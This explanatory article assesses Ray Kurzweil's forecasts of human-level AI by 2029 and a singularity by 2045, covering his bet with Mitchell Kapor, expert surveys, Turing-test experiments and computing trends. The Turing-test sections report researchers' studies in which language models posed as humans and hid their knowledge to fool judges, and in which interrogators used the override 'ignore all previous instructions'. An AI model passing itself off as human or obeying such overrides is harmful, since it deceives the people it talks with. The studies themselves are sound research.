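# Ray Kurzweil's 2022 interview with Lex Fridman: human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045, and merging with AI

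## What did Kurzweil claim in the interview?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has predicted since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In episode 321 of AI researcher Lex Fridman's podcast, published on 17 September 2022, Kurzweil, then 74, stood by that date and by his prediction of 2045 for an event he calls the singularity. Between those dates, he said, people will connect their brains to AI and grow along with it instead of being replaced by it.

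Kurzweil built machines that read printed text and, later, machines that recognised speech. He began forecasting as a way to time his products. "I wasn't inherently a futurist," he told Fridman (1:05:45 in the recording). He worked on character recognition in the 1970s because it needs little computation, and left speech until the 1980s because it needs more (1:06:50). Publishers Weekly, reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), credited him with both inventions but complained of "some bizarre predictions". Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when they work in the laboratory. By 2022 he had been at Google for about ten years.

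The interview took place ten weeks before ChatGPT made a large language model available to the general public. Such models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, already existed, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, but most of Fridman's listeners had probably never talked to one. That June, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. He comes up in the conversation as "this one guy at Google" (13:51).

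It was a friendly talk, and it went everywhere: virtual reality, nuclear war, alien civilisations, God, and the question-answering program Kurzweil had made from his dead father's writings. Fridman had read a preview of the next book and rarely pressed a point. At 39:34 he asked for a probability that people merge with AI as against AI replacing them. Kurzweil replied with the history of work and gave no number, and Fridman moved on to jobs. At the end he thanked his guest for "dreaming about a beautiful future" (1:35:01). The episode is therefore a good record of what Kurzweil believes and a weak test of it; for most of the arguments one has to go to his books. (The audio edition runs about six minutes behind the video. The discussion of brain links, at 14:51 in the video, starts at 20:52 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's own outline.)

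### The terms

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in a 1950 paper. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, without seeing either, and may ask about anything. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that the machine passes if, after a certain time, the judges cannot tell which one is the machine. Turing left the details open, and Kurzweil has his own, much harder version, with expert judges and hours of questioning.

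Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that matches people across mental tasks generally. Kurzweil treats passing the test as the sign that AI has reached this level. In a statement that Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* reproduced, he described a valid pass as "achieving human levels of intelligence". One could dispute this choice of marker, since a machine might convince any judge in conversation and still be unable to do much of what people do.

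"Singularity" is the hardest of the terms to define. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design still better machines, and that human intelligence "would be left far behind". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later applied the word singularity to this kind of runaway improvement. Kurzweil quotes both men, but in his version human intelligence joins with machines and grows so much that nobody today can picture what follows. The same difference appears in the first two minutes of the episode, though neither speaker remarks on it. Fridman introduces the singularity as the point beyond which superintelligent AI transforms the world. When he asks Kurzweil to define it, Kurzweil says that it is where computers "change who we are" (1:31). The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book, called the concept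 "somewhat hard to pin down by design", which seems fair.

Kurzweil uses "the merger" to mean linking a brain and an AI so closely that they work as one mind. This would require a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer.

### The schedule

"A key thing is 2029, when computers will pass the Turing test," Kurzweil said at 1:42. He first published that date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and repeated it in 2005 as "by the end of the 2020s". His first book, written in the 1980s, predicted only that this would happen in the first half of the twenty-first century. He was pleased that other people's forecasts had moved toward his, and mentioned that the forecast on Metaculus (the machine transcript has "Meticulous") had just reached 2030.

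Fridman wondered whether passing the test would require something other than a language model. "No, I think it will be a large language model," Kurzweil answered (7:56), though such models "have to go beyond what they're doing now". He thought the models of 2022 lacked the ability to put several facts together. He described a model that works out that ten elephants have forty legs but fails when someone asks about eleven (6:55).

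Kurzweil expected much of the improvement in AI to come from larger models. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. He said that models with 10 billion of them "didn't work very well", models with 100 billion worked fairly well, and models with a trillion were coming (20:06; he says "bytes", but his own explanation makes clear that he means parameters). As an illustration, he imagined a model with a single parameter, which checks for a trunk and, if it finds one, reports an elephant. More parameters allow finer distinctions. He added that human beings have "a little bit more" than 100 billion (21:14). This comparison is loose, because in his 2005 book he gave the brain a hundred trillion connections, a thousand times as many if one connection counts as one parameter. The slip matters because he explains the merger in the same way, saying that linking the brain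 to a computer would let a person make more distinctions.

Kurzweil also said that by the end of the decade, medicine will "advance my life expectancy more than a year every year" (1:27:38). He calls this threshold longevity escape velocity and said that people who look after themselves very diligently will reach it first. In the questions and answers he wrote for *The Singularity Is Near*, he had expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and to let us overcome most major diseases by then. That did not happen, so I put little weight on the new date.

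The second step comes in the 2030s, "when we can actually connect our neocortex" to computers (14:55). The neocortex is the outer layer of the brain, where Kurzweil locates thinking. He pictures it as a pyramid of levels and wants to attach what he calls brain extenders to its fairly small top (17:41). He compares a linked brain to a smartphone, which "would be pretty stupid" without a connection (15:17) because its usefulness comes from distant computers, the cloud. A linked brain would use those computers in the same way, but nobody would have to find a phone and turn it on. He concedes that the devices of 2022 were far too slow for this.

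Kurzweil's dates for this step have been less consistent than his dates for the other two. According to the publisher's description of his book *The age of spiritual machines*, information would flow straight into our brains around 2030. In *The Web Within Us*, an article from the same year, Kurzweil (1999) expected neural implants in the 2020s that would not be only for people with disabilities. By 2005 he was predicting billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, in the brain's capillaries, and he thought the nonbiological part of our intelligence would predominate by the 2030s. The predicted decade has stayed roughly the same, but the device and the order of events have changed.

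Kurzweil claimed that by 2045 we will "multiply our intelligence many millions fold" (31:16). He said "It's just very hard to imagine what that will be like," which is why he borrows the word "singularity" from physics, where no information gets out of a black hole. The date first appeared in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces the date largely to extrapolation from computer hardware, plus a guess at how much machine computation would upend society.

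In 2005, however, Kurzweil compared machines with humanity, writing that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The figure he gave Fridman is instead about how far people extend their own minds. Neither figure comes with a way to measure it, and predictions about a future that is by definition hard to imagine are hard to check. The 2029 claim is much easier to check, because someone can at least run the test.

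### Evolution in six stages

Good's argument leaves people behind, but Kurzweil expects them to merge with AI, partly because of how he views the history of the universe. He divides it into six stages, or epochs, which he sketched for Fridman from 35:52 and had set out in full in 2005. Each stage stores and processes information in its own way, and each uses the methods of the one before to produce the next. Physics and chemistry come first, with information in the structure of atoms. Chemistry gives rise to life, which keeps its information in DNA. Life produces brains, and brains, with the help of hands, produce technology. Kurzweil stresses the importance of the thumb, because whales and elephants have bigger brains than we do but cannot strip a branch and carve a point on it (37:04).

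Kurzweil says we are now in the fourth stage. The fifth is the merger of human technology with human intelligence. In the sixth, "the universe wakes up" (1:18:55) as intelligence spreads outward from Earth. Kurzweil would send swarms of nanobots rather than "very soft, squishy creatures like humans" (1:19:07).

The stages also get shorter. Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on logarithmic scales, with how long ago each occurred on one axis and the time until the next one on the other. The points fell roughly on a straight line. On his chart, the first complex cells came two billion years after the first life, and the Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. To show that he had not just picked convenient events, he combined fifteen lists by other people and got the same slope. This is weaker support than it seems, because everyone who draws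 up such a list lives at the recent end of it, and recent events look numerous and important from there.

On this view, connecting a brain to a computer continues a very old process, and it would be odd if it stopped with us. Fridman asked whether technology would supersede us while we "ride along". Kurzweil replied, "And we ride along, but a lot of people don't see that" (38:50).

But the stages are equally consistent with machines replacing us. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kurzweil cites in the 2005 book, also saw machines as the next step in evolution, and he called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", which implies that they would take over after we are gone. The sequence of atoms, DNA, brains and tools doesn't establish whether the fifth stage includes the people who made it. Kurzweil partly answers this by broadening the definition of "human", writing in 2005 that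 "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological." By that definition, a world with no biological people left could still count as human, which wouldn't reassure most people who ask whether AI will replace us.

### Would the machine be conscious?

Kurzweil said that if a machine really passes the Turing test, "I would believe that it's conscious" (8:24). He did not think the language models of 2022, including LaMDA, were conscious. He called this view "really a philosophical belief" (9:16), because "I can't take an entity and prove that it's conscious" (9:22). He thinks we are in the same position with other people, whom we take to be conscious because they seem to be, and that we start to disagree when we get to animals.

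Kurzweil still considered the question of consciousness important, and said that a world in which nobody was conscious "may as well not exist" (9:49). His old teacher Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used to dismiss consciousness as unscientific, but Kurzweil observed that Minsky treated the people he met as if they were conscious (10:13).

Fridman asked about the ethics of switching such a machine off. Kurzweil thought this would differ from a human death because someone could store a copy of the program and restart it later (12:40). He did not settle what we would owe the machine.

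Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 "a large fraction of people" would believe that AI systems are conscious, and that this belief would spread gradually as the systems lost their obvious faults (14:32). He acknowledged that some people already found the chatbots of 2022 convincing, but he did not, because those programs had not faced hours of questions from a judge who knew their weaknesses.

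## Will AI reach human level by 2029?

A computer will probably pass Kurzweil's version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. Recent language models fool ordinary judges about half the time, although those judges had less time or less expertise than he wants. It is less clear whether passing would mean that the machine is as capable as a person, and most surveyed experts expect human-level AI about two decades later than he does.

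On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil said that the judge in his hours-long test should be "fairly sophisticated" about what computers can and can't do (5:28). He thought that even an average engineer might miss a machine's weaknesses. He remembered Turing settling for 15 minutes, which he considered too short. Turing actually mentioned five minutes, in a prediction that after about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the correct identification. Kurzweil then said that it might take "days or weeks" to be really convinced (6:32), which leaves the length of his test rather vague. Twenty years earlier, he had committed to more exact terms.

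### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that a computer with no human experiences could not fool a smart judge who asked about them.

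Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Kurzweil and Kapor (or their stand-ins) pick a third person to join them on a committee, which chooses three judges and three human "foils". The foils compete with the computer to seem human and must be strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews the computer and every foil by text for two hours each, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories. Afterwards, each judge labels each of the four as human or machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges.

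There is also a ranking test. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the medians of at least two foils. Suppose the judges rank them like this:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

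The computer's median rank of 3 is higher than those of foils B and C, so it passes, even though foil A did better. Without the ranking, a computer could pass just because lenient judges labeled everybody human.

These rules still have gaps. They do not require the judges to know anything about AI, so the committee would have to insist on it. A session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil did not specify how many the computer has to pass. The judges and foils must also be human as the word was understood in 2001, with no machine enhancing their intelligence from inside or outside their bodies. This would exclude anyone who had merged with AI, as Kurzweil expects people to do in the 2030s.

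The bet is still open. Committee members can call for an early session if they find the money for it, and the last session is due in 2029. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins.

Kurzweil has not tried to claim success from a weak pass of the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

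Forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) posted *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and by 30 October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave him an 85% chance. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were less confident, putting the probability at 60% in July 2025 in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The Manifold question counts only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, so part of the difference may be doubt about whether anyone will organise 24 hours of interviews in time, rather than doubt about AI.

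### Did the experts agree with him?

Kurzweil told Fridman that "AI experts now basically agree with me" (3:31), citing the Metaculus forecast, which he said had moved from 2042 to 2030 in about a year. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so it is not a poll of AI experts.

The forecast date also depended heavily on how the question defined AGI. On 31 October 2022, six weeks after the episode, the Metaculus median was 2028 for "weak" AGI and 2040 for "strong" AGI, according to Rose Hadshar's post with the Forecasting Research Institute. The strong version included a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine, and a robot able to assemble a model car, while the weak version included a much easier conversation test. Leaving the robot aside, Kurzweil's test is closer to the strong version, so he cited the wrong date. He may even have mixed the two up, since forecasters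 Hadshar quotes gave 2042 as the Metaculus date for AGI in 2022.

A better comparison is a forecasting tournament that the institute held that year. Participants predicted when a single AI system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and also answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The experts' median was 2046. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, was 2060. The experts' 90% range began in 2029, so they regarded Kurzweil's date as possible but very unlikely. Only about two dozen experts answered, nine of them specialists in the subject, so the exact years aren't very reliable. Still, it would be hard to say that the experts agreed with Kurzweil. One team listed his forecast among its reasons for an earlier date.

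That same summer, 738 machine-learning researchers answered a survey by AI Impacts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2059 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than holding a conversation, so one could expect machines to pass the Turing test by 2029 and still agree with the survey's forecast. But Kurzweil treated the test as a sign of human-level intelligence, so he can't claim the support of people who expect human-level intelligence thirty years later than he does.

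He also told Fridman that Stanford had been so alarmed by his 1999 prediction that it held an international conference and polled AI experts. He said their average answer was 100 years, and that 20% thought it would never happen while 80% thought it would, but not in their lifetimes (2:36). He named no publication, and the figures are odd because an average can't include people who answered "never". He may have been remembering an April 2000 symposium at Stanford, which was a public debate rather than a worldwide poll. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter assembled a panel, including Kurzweil, to debate whether robots would replace humanity by 2100.

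The poll Kurzweil described would also not have been the first of its kind, contrary to his claim. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American researchers, and nearly all of them expected machines with adult human intelligence to take at least twenty years.

Expert forecasts have since moved closer to Kurzweil's, but they are still later than his. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, the date for machines that outperform people at every task fell from 2059 to 2047. The researchers also gave a 10% chance of reaching that point by 2027. But their date for when every human occupation would become fully automatable was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a reason to be cautious about quoting a single year as the view of the field.

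The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts called LEAP. In April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. This assumption makes the median earlier than it would otherwise be, because it excludes the possibility that AGI arrives later or never.

### Machines that have taken the test

Researchers have been running Turing tests on language models, and the models have done well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then choose which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games played by students and paid online participants.

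The results depended heavily on the instructions Jones and Bergen gave the model. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators picked it over the real person 73% of the time. When they gave it some background about the game and told it simply to convince the interrogator that it was human, interrogators picked it 36% of the time. As a check, they also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Interrogators chose it 23% of the time, so they could usually, but not always, detect a poor imitation.

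Interrogators had only five minutes to split between two conversations, and the median game contained eight messages. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, therefore added an experiment with 15-minute games. Interrogators still mistook GPT-5, playing the same young person, for the human in 59% of 150 games. But even 15 minutes is far less than the two hours per candidate in Kurzweil's bet.

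In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. With no time limit, only one interrogator in 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand mistook the machine for the person. They suggest that short time limits may explain the successes elsewhere. But they tested GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and that seems at least as good an explanation. Even in the five-minute games, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA.

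A longer test of a newer model supports that reading. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected it to fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also had the model write its own instructions for passing as human, so that its success would depend less on the researchers' skill. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count either way.

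This experiment comes closest to Kurzweil's conditions but still falls short of them. Judges asked only about five questions each, since they were also answering someone else's questions and writing down reasons for their choices. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, so that judges couldn't identify the model by the length of its own. 36 verdicts are too few to rule out that such judges would be right nearly two times in three over more games.

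The judge's methods may matter more than the length of the test. Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial language as proof of a human author, but only two of the 23 assessments made on this basis were correct, because the model usually wrote more casually than the human. Judges who probed for known limitations of language models did better, although this rests on only 24 assessments. Jones and Bergen likewise found that interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions.

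This supports Kurzweil's demand for a judge who knows how the machines fail. But interrogators in the American experiments who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate than the rest. Jones and Bergen leave to future work tests with real experts and tests lasting hours.

Kapor's argument has fared worse than his bet might suggest. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked, presumably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. An earlier experiment that Segersven and Henttonen describe gives his argument some support. In it, a language model mastered rock climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge with an unusual hobby might still be able to identify the machine, given two hours.

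### Better than experts and still not human

Kurzweil's complaint that models could not combine a few facts is now out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

Models can also complete much longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, while plenty of human work is messier. Even so, difficulty with chains of reasoning can no longer explain why these systems remain below human level.

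But none of this helps a machine pass for a person, and some of it makes passing harder. A witness who can prove a theorem in seconds is obviously not an ordinary person. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. To pass, a model has to hide most of what it knows, work out which mistakes a person would make, and make them. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models could behave like people when told how but were less able to work out how on their own. The gap between 73% and 36% reflects this, since the model had the same knowledge in both cases.

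A machine could therefore surpass experts in mathematics but fail Kurzweil's test because nobody had trained it to act like a person, or pass the test and still be unable to hold down a job. Metaculus forecasters seem to have distinguished between passing the test and doing a job. When they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet, they put the chance that an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months at 13% before 2030.

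Some researchers would rather not measure AI against people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge University, describes their article in *Science*, which proposes judging AI partly by whether it has a suitable range of abilities and how well it works with people. That may be a better way to evaluate AI, but we couldn't use it to check whether Kurzweil was right about 2029.

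### What he has said since

Kurzweil still holds to his forecast date of around 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September 2026. However, he has changed what he expects to happen then.

In a Guardian interview in June 2024, Kurzweil distinguished human-level intelligence from AGI. He defined human-level intelligence as matching the most skilled people in a particular field, and he expected AI to do this in most respects by 2029. A few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, might take some years longer. He now used "AGI" to mean AI that can do everything any human can do, and do it better, and he expected it to arrive at the same time as human-level intelligence.

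This is much harder than convincing three judges in a chat. It also seems inconsistent, because an AI that still can't match the best screenwriters in 2029 can't yet do everything any human can do. If a computer wins him the bet but is still worse than the best people in several fields, Kurzweil could point to the test, or to the phrase "in most respects", and say he was right.

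## Do computing trends and brain implants support the 2030s and 2045 dates?

Computing trends give some support to the 2045 date, but brain implants give very little to a merger with AI in the 2030s. Computing is getting cheaper, but at the recent rate a dollar would buy about 10,000 times more computing in 2045 than in 2022, far short of Kurzweil's "many millions". Implants already let a few paralysed people move a cursor with their brain signals. Merging with AI would also require sending knowledge or reasoning into the brain, which nobody knows how to do.

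### The two charts

Kurzweil showed Fridman two charts. The first plots price-performance, the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, from 1939 to 2021. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means price-performance grew exponentially. People often call this trend Moore's law, after the Intel co-founder who noticed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. In the interview, Kurzweil objected to the name because the trend began decades before Intel, with relays, and continued through vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits (28:20). He expects another technology to replace today's chips when they reach their limits.

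Economists have confirmed the growth. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion over calculation by hand, depending on the standard used. He also found that growth sped up sharply around the Second World War, where Kurzweil's chart begins. The chart therefore covers only the fast period and can't show that technology in general grows like this. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

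The research group Epoch AI has more recent figures, which divide the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, this performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rapid rise as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the rate is nearly the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 has about 37 times the performance per dollar that the company's P100 had at its launch in 2016.

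The second chart plots training compute, the total computation used to create an AI model, from 2010 to 2022. Kurzweil said it doubled every six months. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, which is slightly faster. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ eight years later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

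The problem with using this chart, as Kurzweil himself pointed out, is that training compute has grown faster than costs have fallen, so creating a model has become "a greater investment" (31:06). Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year while costs grow 3.5-fold, each dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and the rest of the growth comes from higher spending. That 1.4-fold gain is roughly the rate on the first chart.

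Companies are still paying for this growth. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But costs can't keep growing 3.5 times a year until 2045, because a training run that cost $1 million in 2022 would then cost about $3 quintillion, tens of thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Another source of growth may end much sooner. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but that would add to the cost.

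### How many millions?

Kurzweil did not explain to Fridman how he got from these charts to his prediction that our intelligence will multiply "many millions fold" by 2045. The projected increase depends almost entirely on which curve one extends over the 23 years from 2022.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Growth, 2022–2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | AI chips since 2023, Epoch AI | about 10,000 times |
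| 18 months | Average of Kurzweil's price-performance figures | about 41,000 times |
| 16 months | Roughly the fast end of Epoch AI's range | about 156,000 times |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's description of the cloud in 2024 | about 8 million times |
| 6 months | Kurzweil's training-compute chart | about 7 × 10¹³ times |

Yearly doubling fits his phrase best. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that the cloud "gets twice as fast every year for the same money". His own chart shows slower growth. He said in the same interview that it starts at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and that its latest value, 81 years later, is 135 billion. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but the two numbers give about 19 quadrillion, or a doubling every 18 months.

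Some people think even this is too fast. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a defence of Kurzweil's chart that extends it to 2023, acknowledges that sober analyses put the doubling time at two to three years. At that rate, price-performance would grow 200 to 2,900 times by 2045.

Kurzweil's reasonable reply is that better software multiplies the gains from better hardware (29:50). If hardware improved 10,000 times, software would need to improve 500 times to bring the total to five million. It could do this by doubling in efficiency every two and a half years, which is plausible. The larger difficulty is that these numbers all measure computation, and nobody knows how to convert computation into intelligence. The computers will also be in data centres, so they will multiply *our* intelligence only if the brain link works.

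### How the 2005 book arrived at 2045

*The Singularity Is Near* offers an actual derivation, which AI Impacts reconstructed. It multiplies what computing will cost by what the world will spend on it, then compares the result with the capacity of human brains:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. By the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then provide at least 10²⁶, as much as all of humanity.
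3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. At the same spending, each year's new machines will provide 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all of humanity.

Kurzweil decided that human intelligence would change profoundly enough to count as a singularity in the mid-2040s, but not in the early 2030s. AI Impacts found it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times. With the growth the book assumes, a threshold of a thousand times would have put the singularity around 2035.

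The spending assumption has held up well. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips alone in the last quarter of 2025, about 16 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023.

The book's assumption about cost has not held up. Its timeline requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 14 years, so price-performance must double every five or six months. Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. At the recent rate, the same billionfold improvement would take about 50 years. Even the first milestone, 10¹⁷, looks late. At the price he quoted in 2024, $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which would reach 10¹⁷ around 2038 if it doubled every 18 months. At these rates, the book's own argument would put the singularity well into the second half of the century instead of 2045.

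### From computation to intelligence

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a different objection in a 2011 article with Mark Greaves, which AI Impacts summarises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. He argued that faster hardware only runs today's software faster, and that human-level AI needs much better software. To get that software, we would have to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought we were unlikely to understand the brain in detail by 2045, because neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously.

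In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book and had responded only to a 2001 essay. The book does address software. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil argued there that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, that databases of scans grow about as fast, and that working models of the brain follow soon after. This argument is weak because a field's data can double every year without its understanding growing as fast.

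Developers avoided the problem by training language models on huge amounts of text, with little help from neuroscience, an approach closest to Allen's third route of building something from scratch. Kurzweil was therefore closer to right about how quickly machines would improve, though not for the reason he gave. But Allen's objection still applies to merging with AI, because a device that adds to a person's thoughts has to work with the brain as it is.

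The economist John Quiggin doubted Kurzweil's expectations for both computer hardware and the wider economy. His 2005 review, reposted in October in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), noted that the chip industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. Chip makers have since gone further. He was more persuasive about the rest of the economy. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. He also saw "a lot of hype but little real progress" in nanotechnology, partly because the word was being used for ordinary electronics with very small parts. That description is still fair two decades later, and Kurzweil's brain link depends on nanotechnology.

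The new subtitle of Quiggin's post compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. Many people now expect it much sooner because AI has begun to do AI research. If AI systems design better ones, AI can improve without waiting for cheaper chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel hosted later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil was more cautious than Patel, but his median date for full automation was 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that leaders in Silicon Valley believe the turning point has already come.

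These forecasts are about machines, and none of them requires anyone to have an implant. If they are right, something like Good's intelligence explosion could happen by 2045 even if Kurzweil's version, in which people's own minds grow, does not. Kurzweil himself has blurred the difference. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he kept the 2045 date but described the singularity as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

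### How his earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil has counted 127 of 147 earlier predictions as correct, or 86%. Twelve of those were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late.

Independent counts are much lower. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had nine volunteers grade 172 predictions about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group of volunteers judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". In a 2020 follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, assessors rated more than half of the same book's predictions for 2019 as strongly wrong.

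The counts differ partly because Kurzweil's wording can be read in different ways. One of Armstrong's readers thought Kurzweil called something common as soon as anyone could buy it. Splitting predictions also changes the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions, so a volunteer could mark the first false and still mark the second true, though it took no foresight. These problems don't make 42% a bad result, because many of the predictions were quite specific and few people had tried anything similar.

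Another reader observed that Kurzweil's predictions about software did better than those about hardware or biology. Live captions and translation in conversation arrived, though late, but carbon nanotube chips did not. His predictions about life extension have also slipped. In 2001 he expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In 2022 he told Fridman that this would happen by the end of the 2020s, and two years later he told Science Friday that it would happen between 2029 and 2035. His record is therefore a reason to trust his 2030s date for the brain link less than his 2029 date for passing the Turing test, because the link needs new hardware and much new biology, while the test is a software problem.

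### Linking a brain to the cloud

Kurzweil says the neocortex has about 300 million modules (42:58). He arranges them in a pyramid, where a low level might detect an edge and a high one might recognise irony. A device attached to the small top would need fewer connections, and modules in the cloud could then multiply the total by perhaps a million. He still prefers nanobots. Subsense (2026), a company working on brain–computer interfaces, quotes a 2003 statement in which he called them "a significant improvement" on surgical implants.

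One difficulty is that the top of this pyramid is a level of abstraction, and nobody has found a single patch of tissue that corresponds to it. A surgeon can find the area that controls the hand, but there is no known place to connect an implant that would improve a person's understanding of irony.

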